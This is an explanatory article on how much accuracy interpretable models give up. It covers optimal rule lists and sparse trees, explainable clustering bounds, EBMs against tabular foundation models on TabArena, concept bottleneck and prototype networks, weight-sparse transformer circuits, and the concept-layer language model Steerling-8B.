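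I think "myth" is too strong a word for the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in general, but it may be about right for noisy tabular data. Even there, it is a claim about what usually happens, and only comparisons on real datasets can test it.

### Finding the simple model

Requiring interpretability can lower accuracy when a simple, accurate model exists but a lender can't find it. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 200 billion ways to build a complete decision tree three questions deep, and about $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ ways to build one four questions deep. Semenova, Rudin and Parr note in an earlier version of their paper, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), that finding the best small tree or rule list can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Sometimes even finding a good approximation is too hard.

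CART avoids the search by choosing one question at a time, whichever looks best at that point. It never goes back to check whether a first question that looked worse would have led to a better tree. According to Parikh, researchers who listed all the near-optimal small trees found that CART rarely produced one of them. So when a CART tree loses to a neural network, the result doesn't show that every small tree would. Rudin reports that newer methods can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. That removes much of the practical difficulty, although the worst cases remain hard.

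Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the difficulty is provable, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The example uses rules with three alternatives, such as "reject if the applicant has late payments and high debt, or has no income, or has a short history and a recent default". Even if the data follow such a rule exactly, no method can learn rules of this form quickly in general.

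Learning becomes feasible if the method may return the rule in a longer form, as a list of conditions that must all hold, each satisfied by any one of three facts. With 20 features there are 64,000 possible conditions. The method can start with all of them and cross out every condition that some rejected applicant fails to meet. The resulting list can predict well, but it may be far too long for anyone to follow. It also takes more examples to learn, since the number required grows with the cube of the number of features, while for the short rule it grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The short rule is just as accurate, but to a developer who can't find it, requiring a short rule will seem to lower accuracy.

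### A provable cost in clustering

Researchers have proved how large the loss can be for clustering, which divides data into $k$ groups without labels, for example to sort customers into market segments. The $k$-medians method looks for $k$ centres that minimise the total distance from each point to its nearest centre, and $k$-means does the same with squared distances. The borders between the groups can depend on every feature at once.

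*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a small decision tree has to define the groups instead. Each question in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, and each of the $k$ leaves is one group. The price of explainability is the factor by which this restriction raises the total cost in the worst case. The restriction can only raise the cost or leave it unchanged, because the cost is measured on the same data that is clustered and there is no estimation error to reduce.

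For $k$-medians, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that the price is at most

$$1 + H_{k-1}, \qquad H_{k-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{k-1}$$

This guarantee is a factor of about 3.8 for 10 clusters and 6.2 for 100. They also constructed datasets on which every such tree has an objective value at least about $\ln k$ times that of the best ordinary clustering, so nobody can improve the guarantee much for large $k$.

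The upper limit comes from a method that starts with an ordinary clustering and makes random cuts between its centres until each centre has its own leaf. In its worst case, a point lies at distance 1 from its own centre and at a large distance $D$ from all the others, each in the direction of a different feature. While $j$ other centres remain, the next cut separates the point from its own centre with probability $1/(jD+1)$. If it does, the point ends up with a centre about $D$ away, so this possibility adds $D/(jD+1)$, or nearly $1/j$, to the expected distance. Summing over $j$ from $k-1$ down to 1 gives $H_{k-1}$, on top of the original distance of 1. The hard part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement is worse.

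For $k$-means, the penalty is much larger, growing at least in proportion to $k$ and at most in proportion to $k \ln\ln k$. This is because $k$-means squares distances, so assigning a point to a centre ten times as far away multiplies that point's contribution to the error by a hundred. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) still gives these bounds as the best known. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent has since proved that a method without random cuts can reach the $k$-medians guarantee if the number of clusters or of features is fixed.

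These are worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller on ordinary data. For data that come from a mixture of distributions, *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) derives a limit on the loss that depends on how far the tree moves points from their proper centres, relative to the normal spread within a cluster. If the tree misplaces few points, its clustering is nearly as good as the best clustering possible without a tree.

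The price of explainability also falls if the tree can be more complex. In *Explainable k-means. Don't be greedy, plant bigger trees!*, Makarychev and Shan (2021) showed that allowing slightly more than $k$ clusters reduces it for $k$-means from roughly $k$ to roughly $\log^2 k$. Argov and Wagner mention that cuts that combine several features can reproduce any $k$-means clustering exactly, which eliminates the price, but such a tree is arguably harder to explain.

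### Can explaining a prediction improve it?

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that the trade-off arises because developers treat explanation and prediction as separate goals. Li's system uses a language model in three roles. One agent writes an explanation in the form of rules based on labelled examples. One such rule is that a high balance makes a customer who joined recently more likely to leave. A second agent uses the rules to predict new cases, and a third studies the errors and revises the explanation. The system repeats this until the errors stop falling, and combines the explanations from many runs.

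Li tested it on data about 165,034 bank customers, predicting who would leave. The full system was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the same language model without explanations. But a version that went through the three steps only once scored 73.6%, so writing explanations helped only with repeated correction. A test on data from a live-streaming platform gives better evidence that the content of the explanations matters. There, the full system scored 77.1% and the best specialised model 76.1%, while a version trained repeatedly with uninformative text of the same length did worse than the specialised models.

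This doesn't conflict with the analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues, because Li never limited the system to models that a person can follow. The language model that reads the rules is still a black box, and the rules give it extra input. Li's proof that good explanations exist also assumes much of the connection between explanation and accuracy, because it assumes that a badly wrong explanation can't lead to nearly optimal predictions. Finally, Li uses "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches the real relationships between features and outcomes, so a faithful explanation in this sense could still be a poor description of how the model reached its prediction.

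## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

On tabular data, such as records of past loans or hospital admissions, a good interpretable model is on average zero to five percentage points less accurate than a strong black box. The loss depends on which two models are compared. Black boxes have improved quickly since 2025, so older comparisons tend to understate the current loss.

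### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe a method called CORELS that finds the best possible list by its own measure and proves that no better one exists. The measure adds a charge for length to the error rate:

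$$\text{score} = \text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule lowers the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. The penalty also makes the search manageable. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.35, and the first three rules of another list already misclassify 33% of all cases. Whatever rules come next, that list will score at least $0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36$, so the search can skip every list that starts with those three rules.

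Generalised optimal sparse decision trees (GOSDT) apply the same idea to trees, with a penalty for each leaf. GOSDT first turns every feature into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has more than two late payments. Different orders of questions can lead to the same group of applicants, so it finds the best subtree for each group once and reuses the result.

The standard example of an interpretable model that loses no accuracy is a list of three rules that does about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Both are right about two times in three. The COMPAS formula is secret and can use up to 137 facts about a person. The CORELS algorithm learned the three rules from the records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20,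 for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

COMPAS's makers didn't build it from these records, so a fairer comparison is with a black box trained on the same data. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also did no better than the list. But police arrested about 45% of the defendants again, so a model that always predicted no rearrest would be right 55% of the time, and the best models reach only about 67%. A complex model has little room to improve on a simple one when outcomes are this noisy, so the result is weak evidence about datasets with more predictive features.

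### Additive models and the EBM

A generalised additive model, such as the one for pneumonia, allows more detail than a short list of rules. Its curves $f_i$ and pair terms $f_{ij}$ replace the weighted features of logistic regression:

$$z = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A made-up loan model might have $b = -2$. Two late payments add 0.9, a debt ratio of 0.5 adds 1.1 and a one-year-old account adds 0.3. The pair term for late payments on a young account adds another 0.2. The total is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% risk of default. A loan officer can look up each of these numbers on a graph.

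The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Caruana and others developed at Microsoft, is a widely used version. Training starts with every curve flat. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree that uses only the first feature to predict the model's current errors, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through all the features this way for up to thousands of rounds, until the error on held-out data stops falling. Because each step is small and the features take turns, the model doesn't attribute all of a shared effect to the first of several related features.

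All the trees for late payments use only that feature, so together they add up to one curve with many small steps. The procedure can discard the trees and keep the curve. It then finds the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining errors, keeps a limited number of them, and fits a joint term for each pair in the same way. The model can't directly represent a pattern that depends on three or more features at once. Boosted trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the usual black boxes for tabular data, can represent such patterns because they are built from larger trees that combine features freely.

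### Comparisons before the foundation models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched widely for good settings for each model, which took 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This counts against the belief that only black boxes can be accurate, but because it rules out only a strict trade-off, additive models could still be slightly less accurate on average.

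A much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), ranks 16 interpretable methods against one another but includes no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy any of the methods lose. It tested them on 216 real datasets, 137 for regression (predicting a quantity) and 79 for choosing between two classes. The count of 16 includes a method twice if it handles both kinds of task.

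The study by Billa and colleagues does help a developer who has already decided on an interpretable model. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, were consistently the best for regression. For classification, the ranking of methods wasn't stable, and measurable properties of a dataset, such as its size or how nearly linear it is, didn't reliably predict which method would work best, so a lender would have to try several. Methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

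Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared an EBM directly with black-box models in *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research by hand and kept 51, rejecting the rest as duplicates, too small, not really tabular or otherwise unsuitable. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and also built an ensemble that averages the predictions from several settings.

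They ranked the results with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each dataset works like a match between two models, and the one with the lower error wins. The ratings are set so that the difference between two models predicts how often the first will beat the second:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

In June 2025 the tuned and ensembled EBM had a rating of 1292, and the leader, a neural network called RealMLP, had 1569. The 277-point gap means RealMLP should have the lower error on about 83% of datasets.

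Both models in that comparison were tuned and used an ensemble of settings. With tuning alone, the EBM scored 1236, about the same as XGBoost with default settings (1229). So a developer who would otherwise have run XGBoost untuned would have lost no accuracy on average by tuning an EBM instead, though one prepared to tune and combine the strongest black boxes would usually have lost some.

### Tabular foundation models

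According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, which makes tabular foundation models, these models have since replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A lender, for example, gives it the records of past customers along with those of new applicants, and it predicts the applicants' outcomes without further training.

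*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists all 99 entries on the TabArena leaderboard as of October 2026. Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model, ranked first, and the tuned and ensembled EBM ranked 58th.

| TabArena entry | Elo, June 2025 | Elo, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1569 (RealMLP) | 1957 (Kumo-Tabular) |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1532 | 1410 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1292 | 1254 |
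| EBM, tuned | 1236 | 1220 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1229 | 1209 |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 1000 |

The EBM's gap to the leader has grown from 277 points to 703, which raises the leader's expected win rate against it from 83% to 98%. The two gaps aren't on quite the same scale, because both leaderboards fix the default random forest at 1000 but the other ratings depend on which models are competing. The EBM's gap to LightGBM shrank from 240 points to 156, probably because of the new competitors rather than changes to either model. The change in scale seems to have compressed the differences between older models, so it is unlikely to explain why the EBM's gap to the leader grew.

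A second measure on the leaderboard supports the same conclusion. The error of the best entry on each dataset was lower than the EBM's by an average of 14.4% in June 2025 and 20.6% in October 2026. For a two-class problem the error is 1 minus the AUC, so if an EBM had an AUC of 0.85, an error 20.6% lower would mean an AUC of 0.88. This measure overstates what a developer gives up by using an EBM, because nobody knows in advance which of 99 entries will do best on a given dataset. Even compared with Kumo-Tabular, the best entry on each dataset had an error 4.4% lower on average.

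The gap has widened because the black boxes improved while the EBM did not. The EBM is still far ahead of the simplest interpretable models. Linear and logistic regression, tuned and ensembled, scored 988 in October 2026, below the default random forest.

### Rank and size of loss

An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that is 0.1 points more accurate on every dataset would get the same rating as one that is 10 points more accurate, so a 98% win rate doesn't show that the loss in accuracy is large.

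*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) compares models that predict, before admission, whether applicants to Danish universities will complete their degrees. The best model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), had an AUC of 0.696. Logistic regression had 0.685, and school grade averages, which the universities already use to select students, had at most 0.646. Logistic regression therefore achieved most of the transformer's improvement over grades.

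*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports plain accuracy for many models on four collections of classification datasets, which shows the size of the loss more generally. TabICLv2 is a foundation model, though not the strongest available by late 2026.

| Collection (datasets) | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
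|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The EBM loses at most 2 points compared with CatBoost and is very slightly ahead on one collection. It loses 1.4 to 5.1 points compared with the foundation model. Logistic regression loses 5.9 to 10.8 points. A developer who rejected interpretable models after trying only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy they lose.

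For these figures, Eisenberg and colleagues used no more than 1,600 training rows per dataset. This limit probably favours the foundation model, because Erickson and colleagues had found that foundation models were especially strong on small datasets. Results also differ between datasets, so a particular lender can't tell from the averages what to expect.

The same differences may not hold for future customers. TabArena splits its data at random and leaves out problems where a model must predict later cases from earlier ones, as a lender must. BeyondArena includes such problems, as well as ones where the test cases come from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Earlier foundation models did worse than well-tuned conventional ones on these problems, and Prior Labs reports that even TabPFN-3.5 does worse on them than tuned neural networks when the very large datasets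 are included. This may explain why the EBM's smallest loss in the table, 1.4 points, is on BeyondArena. However, that figure covers all 98 of BeyondArena's classification datasets, so it doesn't isolate the effect of time.

The loss is larger when predicting a quantity than when predicting a category. On 119 regression datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues divided each model's typical error by the spread of the values it had to predict, so that always guessing the average would score about 1. TabICLv2 scored 0.479, CatBoost 0.537 and the EBM 0.601. The EBM's errors were about 25% larger than TabICLv2's and 12% larger than CatBoost's. On the October 2026 leaderboard, the EBM's gap to the leader was also larger for regression, at 1,245 points compared with 627 for classification.

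### Interpretable versions of foundation models

Some researchers have tried to keep a foundation model's accuracy while making part of it readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of a foundation model called TabICL. In their version, KernelICL, the prediction for a new case $x$ is a weighted average of the known outcomes $y_i$ of the training cases:

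$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The network turns every case into a list of numbers, and training cases whose numbers are closer to those of the new case get more weight. If past borrowers who defaulted account for 30% of the weight for an applicant, the predicted risk of default is 30%. A loan officer can see which past borrowers affected the prediction and by how much.

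On 55 datasets, KernelICL had an accuracy of 82.88%. TabICL scored 83.05% when run once and 83.33% in its usual form, which averages 32 runs. Miftachov and colleagues also gave TabICL the same extra training as KernelICL but kept an ordinary final layer, and it scored 82.91%. In that comparison, KernelICL's readable last step lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

But the weights are often too spread out for anyone to read. In the version that scored 82.88%, they were on average about as spread out as an equal split among 29% of the training cases, which would be about 2,900 people in a set of 10,000 past borrowers. A version that used only the five nearest cases was much easier to inspect and scored 81.28%, about 1.8 points below a single run of TabICL. Eisenberg and colleagues ran versions of KernelICL with fixed settings on their four collections, and the better one trailed TabICLv2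 by 0.5 to 4.6 points.

A more basic limit is that the network still determines which borrowers count as similar, and nobody can follow how. An officer who sees that an applicant resembles five people who defaulted may not be able to tell whether the network matched them on debt or on postcode. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL's nearest cases were especially alike in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors. This is encouraging, but it doesn't explain any one match.

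Eisenberg and colleagues propose a model, TICL³, that shows the role of features instead. It fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions on the whole dataset, then corrects it for each new case with a second linear model fitted to up to 400 similar training cases. The prediction is the sum of the two models, so the combined weights show how much each feature added to the score. TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2 and beat the EBM on all four collections.

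But the weights change from one applicant to the next, so there is no single set of graphs for an expert to check, as the doctors could with the pneumonia model. The network also selects the similar cases, so a feature with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction by changing the selection. Both models therefore show that the final step can be made readable with little loss of accuracy, but not that a model a person can follow from start to finish would be as accurate. The EBM comes much closer to being such a model, and on the figures so far it loses more accuracy.

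### Do people understand these models better?

All of these comparisons measure accuracy carefully but assume interpretability rather than testing it. Billa and colleagues acknowledge that they use proxies such as tree size, because interpretability is hard to compare across types of model. If people don't understand the supposedly interpretable models any better, there is no benefit in giving up accuracy to use them.

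In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained interpretable models and black boxes for two public policy problems. They measured how well people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked them how well they felt they understood the model. They found that the black boxes were about as explainable as the interpretable models, and that there was no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They suggest that interpretable models may be harder to understand than researchers assume, and that giving people more information about a model can confuse them.

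This is a serious problem for any claim that a model is interpretable just because it is a tree or a linear model. It partly agrees with the experiment by Slack and colleagues, in which many people made mistakes even with a small decision tree, though they did better with it than with the neural network. But Slack and colleagues gave people the whole model and asked them to run it, whereas a person can learn to anticipate a black box's usual output without knowing how it gets there. That kind of understanding may be enough for someone who uses the model every day, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find the asthma pattern. Neither study tested EBMs with dozens of curves, so there is little evidence on how well people understand the interpretable models that lose the least accuracy.

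## How much capability do neural networks lose when built to be interpretable?

Plotting one curve per feature can make a model readable when the features already mean something to people, as debt ratio does. It doesn't work for image or language models, because a single pixel or word fragment has no such meaning. Developers instead constrain the network so that some of its internal parts have a clear meaning. Making only the last step readable can lower accuracy by as little as a few percentage points, while trying to simplify the whole network can take hundreds of times more computing power.

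### Concepts and prototypes in image networks

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. Given a photograph of a bird, a neural network first estimates human-named concepts, such as black wings or a hooked beak. A simple function, often a weighted sum, then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Developers need training images labelled with the concepts as well as the species, but a person who sees that the network has got the wing colour wrong can correct that estimate and recompute the prediction.

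The bottleneck lowers accuracy if the list of concepts omits something useful. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary network identified the right species about 82% of the time. The bottleneck model reached about 80% when they trained its two stages together and 76% when they trained them separately. On X-rays of arthritic knees, where the concepts were signs that radiologists already look for, the bottleneck model was at least as accurate as the ordinary one.

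A network whose stages are trained together may score better partly because of concept leakage, in which a concept variable carries information beyond what its label describes. Suppose the network outputs 0.93 for "black wings" when shown a crow and 0.97 when shown a raven. Both numbers mean that the wings are black, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the two species apart. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Its weight would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but anyone who relied on the label would misunderstand the reason for that effect.

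Separate training prevents leakage because the second stage learns from the true concept labels instead of the network's estimates. The lack of leakage may explain some of the 4-point difference on birds. But separate training also has the disadvantage that the second stage never learns to correct for the first stage's mistakes. Later designs recover accuracy by representing each concept with several numbers instead of one, which also makes more leakage possible.

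Prototype networks use examples in place of named concepts. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built one that compares patches of a new photograph with patches of training photographs and adds up the similarities to score each species. A user can see that the model chose a species because this wing resembles that one. On bird photographs, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was based on. As with KernelICL, though, the user can't tell which features made the wings match, such as colour or shape.

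### A transformer with almost no connections

In both designs, the network that finds the concepts or similarities is as hard to follow as before. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to simplify the whole computation. In an ordinary network, each concept seems to be spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The team reasoned that a network with very few connections would have none to spare for spreading concepts out like this.

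"Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits" describes small transformers trained to predict the next token in Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They usually started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. The researchers also limited activations, usually keeping the largest quarter at each point in the network.

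To test whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to follow a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether earlier code made the variable a set or a piece of text.

For each task, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, which they call a circuit. The search gives every node (a neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes) an on-off switch, and adjusts the switches to reduce the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A switched-off node always outputs its average value over the training data, so it can't respond to the input. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which a model would get by always giving the correct token a probability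 of 86%.

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by counting the edges in each task's circuit, meaning the nonzero weights that connect its nodes, and averaging the counts over the 20 tasks. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. As a check, they also switched off only the nodes in the circuit and left the rest of the network intact. The model then did very badly on the task, so the rest of the network couldn't do it alone.

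Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which they can't do when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce the extra computation, but not enough for sparse models to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

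The sparse models also showed a trade-off between prediction quality and circuit size. When the total number of weights, including zeros, stayed the same, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights had both better predictions and smaller circuits. It has more possible places to put those weights, and each neuron has fewer of them. More training data also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

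Making sparse models bigger may reduce the loss of capability, but Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model, but think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

### What the circuits show

The circuit for closing quotations is small enough to follow completely. It relies on attention, the part of a transformer that lets one token collect information from earlier ones. Each earlier token offers a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The more closely a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the current token receives. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The circuit then works as follows:

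1. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks. It is positive for both the single and the double kind.
2. Another neuron in that layer records the kind, with a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as the key. The last token's query is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
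4. The head uses the second neuron's output as the value, so the last token receives a positive number. This makes a double mark more likely as the next token, whereas a negative number would favour a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have 41 edges in total, including those used for other tasks, so it might be possible to work out what they do without starting from a particular task.

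A second circuit led to a more impressive result, because it allowed Gao and colleagues to predict an error. The model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later attention head checks whether that average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did, even when the whole network was running. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake.

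Here, understanding the mechanism revealed a fault that a tester might not have thought to look for. But the team interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit was much harder to isolate, since its main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues accept that people may not be able to understand a circuit even if it is small, and that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

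Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the interpretability of these models without choosing tasks in advance. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then removed the weight again on new text to test the rule. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

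In the OpenAI model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Those two models learned from different kinds of text. Drori (2026) allows a fairer comparison, having trained a sparse and an ordinary model with the same architecture on the same stories, and the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that worked. Drori's sparse model keeps an ordinary dense output layer, which recovers some of the capability that a fully sparse model loses.

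### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs took a less demanding approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that makes only its last step readable, much like a concept bottleneck. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right.

For each token, the network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. A language model normally converts this list directly into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

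$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of 33,732 known concepts, with labels such as "Mediterranean cuisine". An automatic system marked where these concepts occur in more than a trillion tokens of training text. The second part, $\hat u$, is a weighted sum of 101,196 further concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains.

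The last step is linear, so the score for each token $y$ splits in the same way. If $W_y$ is the list of weights for that token, then:

$$\text{score}_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

For example, a score of 6.0 for the word "olive" might consist of 3.1 from "Mediterranean cuisine", 0.9 from other known concepts, 1.2 from unlabelled ones and 0.8 from the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each token.

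This split is exact because it counts the residual as a separate part, which would make any split exact. It is useful only if the concepts mean what their labels suggest and the residual is small. Training encourages both by penalising the model for detecting the wrong concepts and by sometimes removing the residual, so that the model learns not to rely on it. Before instruction tuning, the two groups of concepts accounted for 88% of the scores, with contributions summed by absolute value. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so the share that a reader could understand from the known labels alone must be lower.

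Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs also tried removing the residual altogether in a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending from four options, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. They kept the residual because of this loss, and because they didn't know how much worse the loss might be in a larger model.

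Because the residual is included, the three parts always add up to the original $h$, so the last step receives exactly what it would have received without the split. The concept layer shapes what the network learns but doesn't block any information, which helps explain why it reduces capability much less than a strict bottleneck does.

To address leakage, the team also randomly replaced the model's own concept estimates with the true labels during part of training, so that the model couldn't depend on hidden information in the estimates. In a smaller test, they compared a model that continued to receive the true labels half the time with one that stopped receiving them early on. The two were equally capable, but when a language model rated how well each concept's favoured words matched its label, the first model averaged about 3.7 out of 5 and the second 2.6.

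### Does the cost grow with scale?

A concept layer that slightly reduces a small model's capability could reduce a larger model's capability more. To test for this, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, with and without the concept layer, at several sizes and amounts of computing power. They fitted curves of the form $L = aC^{\alpha}$, where $L$ is the lowest loss achievable with computing power $C$. A more negative $\alpha$ means that loss falls faster as computing power increases.

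| Type of model | $\alpha$ without concepts | $\alpha$ with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

For the next-token models, doubling the computing power lowered the loss by about 4.1% without concepts and 4.7% with them. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability shifts the curve of loss against computing power by a small amount that is fixed for each type of model and doesn't grow with scale. They don't treat the faster improvement with concepts as a real advantage. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one but only 4% in Steerling. This holds back the smallest models most and makes the curve look steeper.

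These curves are decent evidence that the loss of capability doesn't grow over the range of computing power they cover, but that range is narrow. The paper describes the experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude, but the amounts it lists for the curves run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to about $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of roughly 50. The ranges for models with and without concepts overlap only between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$.

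The curves are also unreliable far beyond the data. A second type of curve estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. For next-token models, the estimate is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them, which would mean that the interpretable model eventually predicts text much better. Nothing in the design explains such an advantage, and the gap more likely arises because this loss can't be estimated precisely from small models. The 90% interval for the interpretable models runs from 0.49 to 1.59.

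This second type of curve did predict Steerling's own loss fairly well. It predicted 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, even though Steerling used about 250 times more computing power than the largest model used to fit the curve. But this doesn't show how much capability Steerling lost by being interpretable. Measuring that would require another 8-billion-parameter model with the same training and no concept layer, which the experiments don't include.

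The team instead compared Steerling with other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computing power. The table gives average scores on two sets of benchmarks, one for the base models and one for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base, 7 benchmarks | Instruction-tuned, 6 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
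| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling scored about 10% below the average of the others and beat two of them. The instruction-tuned version did worse, at about 26% below. Neither figure measures only the capability lost to interpretability, because less computing power explains some of the gap and other differences in training may explain some too. For instance, Madsen and colleagues found that their training text contained too little mathematics and code, and that hiding too many tokens late in training had hurt the model's general knowledge. They corrected for both in a later stage. The results show that a model with a concept layer can match some ordinary models of its size, but most of those models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind the best of 2026.

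Their most surprising claim is that larger models become easier to understand. In their experiments, models with more computing power detected concepts more accurately, relied less on the residual, kept known and unlabelled concepts more separate, and had concepts that better matched their labels. All four measures concern the concept layer. Separation got worse during instruction tuning, although the other measures held steady or improved.

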